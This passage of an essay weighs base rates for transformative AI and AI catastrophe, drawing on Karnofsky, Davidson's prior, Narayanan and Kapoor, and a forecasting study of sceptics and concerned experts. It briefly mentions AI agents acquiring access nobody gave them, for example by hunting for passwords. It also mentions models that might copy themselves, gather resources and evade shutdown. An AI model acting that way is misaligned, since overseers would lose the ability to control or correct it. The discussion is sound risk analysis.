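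In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, discussed the burden of proof for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He argued that we already know this period is unusual, in response to the possible objection that ours is very unlikely to be the most important century when history could contain thousands of them. For example, the world economy grew far more slowly for most of history, and it can't keep growing at 2% a year for another 8,200 years, because by then it would be more than 10⁷⁰ times its present size, with many of today's economies for every atom in the galaxy.

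Karnofsky's argument is a good reason not to treat our century as one drawn at random. But an unusual century makes many unusual events more likely, so the argument doesn't particularly support the claim that AI will take control. He was also discussing whether transformative AI will arrive, not whether it will cause a catastrophe.

Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy the same year, tried to put a number on the prior for its arrival. He asked how often researchers succeed when a serious field sets out to build an ambitious technology, how often a technology transforms society, and how long notable mathematical conjectures remain open. Such reference classes led him to start with a chance of about 1 in 300 for AGI in the first year of trying, rather than the 1 in 2 that Laplace's rule would give. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is

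1/(300 + n)

Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956. If no system had met Davidson's demanding standard by the end of 2026, the chance of one meeting it in 2027 would be 1 in 370, and the chance by 2100 would be about 17%. The chance by 2100 would be about 6% with a starting chance of 1 in 1,000, about 30% with a starting chance of 1 in 100, and 51% under Laplace's rule. Davidson also tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years, and his central estimate in 2021 was about 20% by 2100.

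The estimate deliberately excludes nearly everything people know about AI, including how well current systems perform, so it is a starting point rather than a forecast. Still, if the most important part of the catastrophe argument has a probability of between 6% and 30% before we look at any AI system, it isn't extraordinary in the sense the sceptic needs.

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected this way of estimating the risk of extinction, arguing that no suitable reference class exists. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of many similar ones, and astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics, but neither method works for extinction by AI. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether someone is good at judging events that are very rare or have never happened. They concluded that governments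 shouldn't base policy on such probabilities.

If the lack of a reference class makes probability estimates unreliable, then both the 5% in Carlsmith's calculation and a sceptic's one in a million are unreliable. The lack of a reference class therefore can't support the claim that credence should be very low. It also doesn't remove the need for a credence, because a government deciding whether to require safeguards has to judge, at least roughly, whether the danger justifies their cost.

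In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because companies have to redesign their work around a new technology and are slow to trust it in dangerous settings. They also think businesses would notice a system that ignored obvious limits in minor tasks long before giving it control over anything important.

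This view also uses a reference class, that of technologies with many uses across the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why such technologies spread slowly, which makes their choice of class better than a bare analogy. But slow adoption offers less protection against agents that can acquire access nobody gave them, for instance by looking for passwords, which an electric motor can't do. How useful electricity is for predicting what AI will do therefore depends partly on how far companies let AI systems act on their own, and on how well they secure whatever those systems aren't supposed to access.

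### What forecasters disagree about

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks the two groups read, debated online, held video calls in pairs and tried to find questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

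They gave probabilities that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in population or output lasting at least a million years. A permanent loss of control that left a large and prosperous population would therefore not have counted.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
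| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, every sceptic was still less worried than every concerned participant. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Both groups also thought it likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. But they disagreed about how long AI would take to surpass people at everything that matters, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked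 by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among concerned participants.

One of the best questions the participants found was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would report that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. After such a report, a sceptic whom the researchers call Flint would go from an estimate of 1.1% to 1.3%, and Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 35%. These are likelihood ratios of about 1.2 and 1.3, so the two nearly agree about how strong the evidence would be. But Riley's prior odds are almost forty times Flint's, and a report with a likelihood ratio so close to 1 would leave them far apart. They also disagree about how surprising the report would be, since Riley gives it a 55% chance and Flint 1%.

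Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary because they had different ideas of what is normal. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than they are.

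Each group could cite precedents. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and one of them mentioned the "Y2K" fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. That isn't a clear precedent, because programmers spent years fixing the fault beforehand. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived on their continents. That comparison is imperfect too, because people design AI systems and can test them before release, and because many other species survived. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arose.

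Sceptics also tended to multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while concerned participants did so for the steps needed for survival. Each group distrusted the other's judgement. The median sceptic said it would make no difference to their view if several leading alignment researchers became much less worried.

The study shows that two months of discussion may not be enough to change priors like these. It doesn't measure how common either view is, because the researchers chose participants who disagreed. Superforecasters' good record is some reason to side with the sceptics, but most of that record concerns questions that were settled within two years. The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 short-term questions from an earlier tournament it ran in 2022. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters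 had predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had said 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the eighth survey, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked when AGI will arrive and what will enable or block it. It also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on human society by 2040, to see how the forecasts had changed. In the next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked for the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any source and then directly caused by AI. Asking both helps to distinguish people who think AI is especially dangerous from people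 who expect disasters of every kind.
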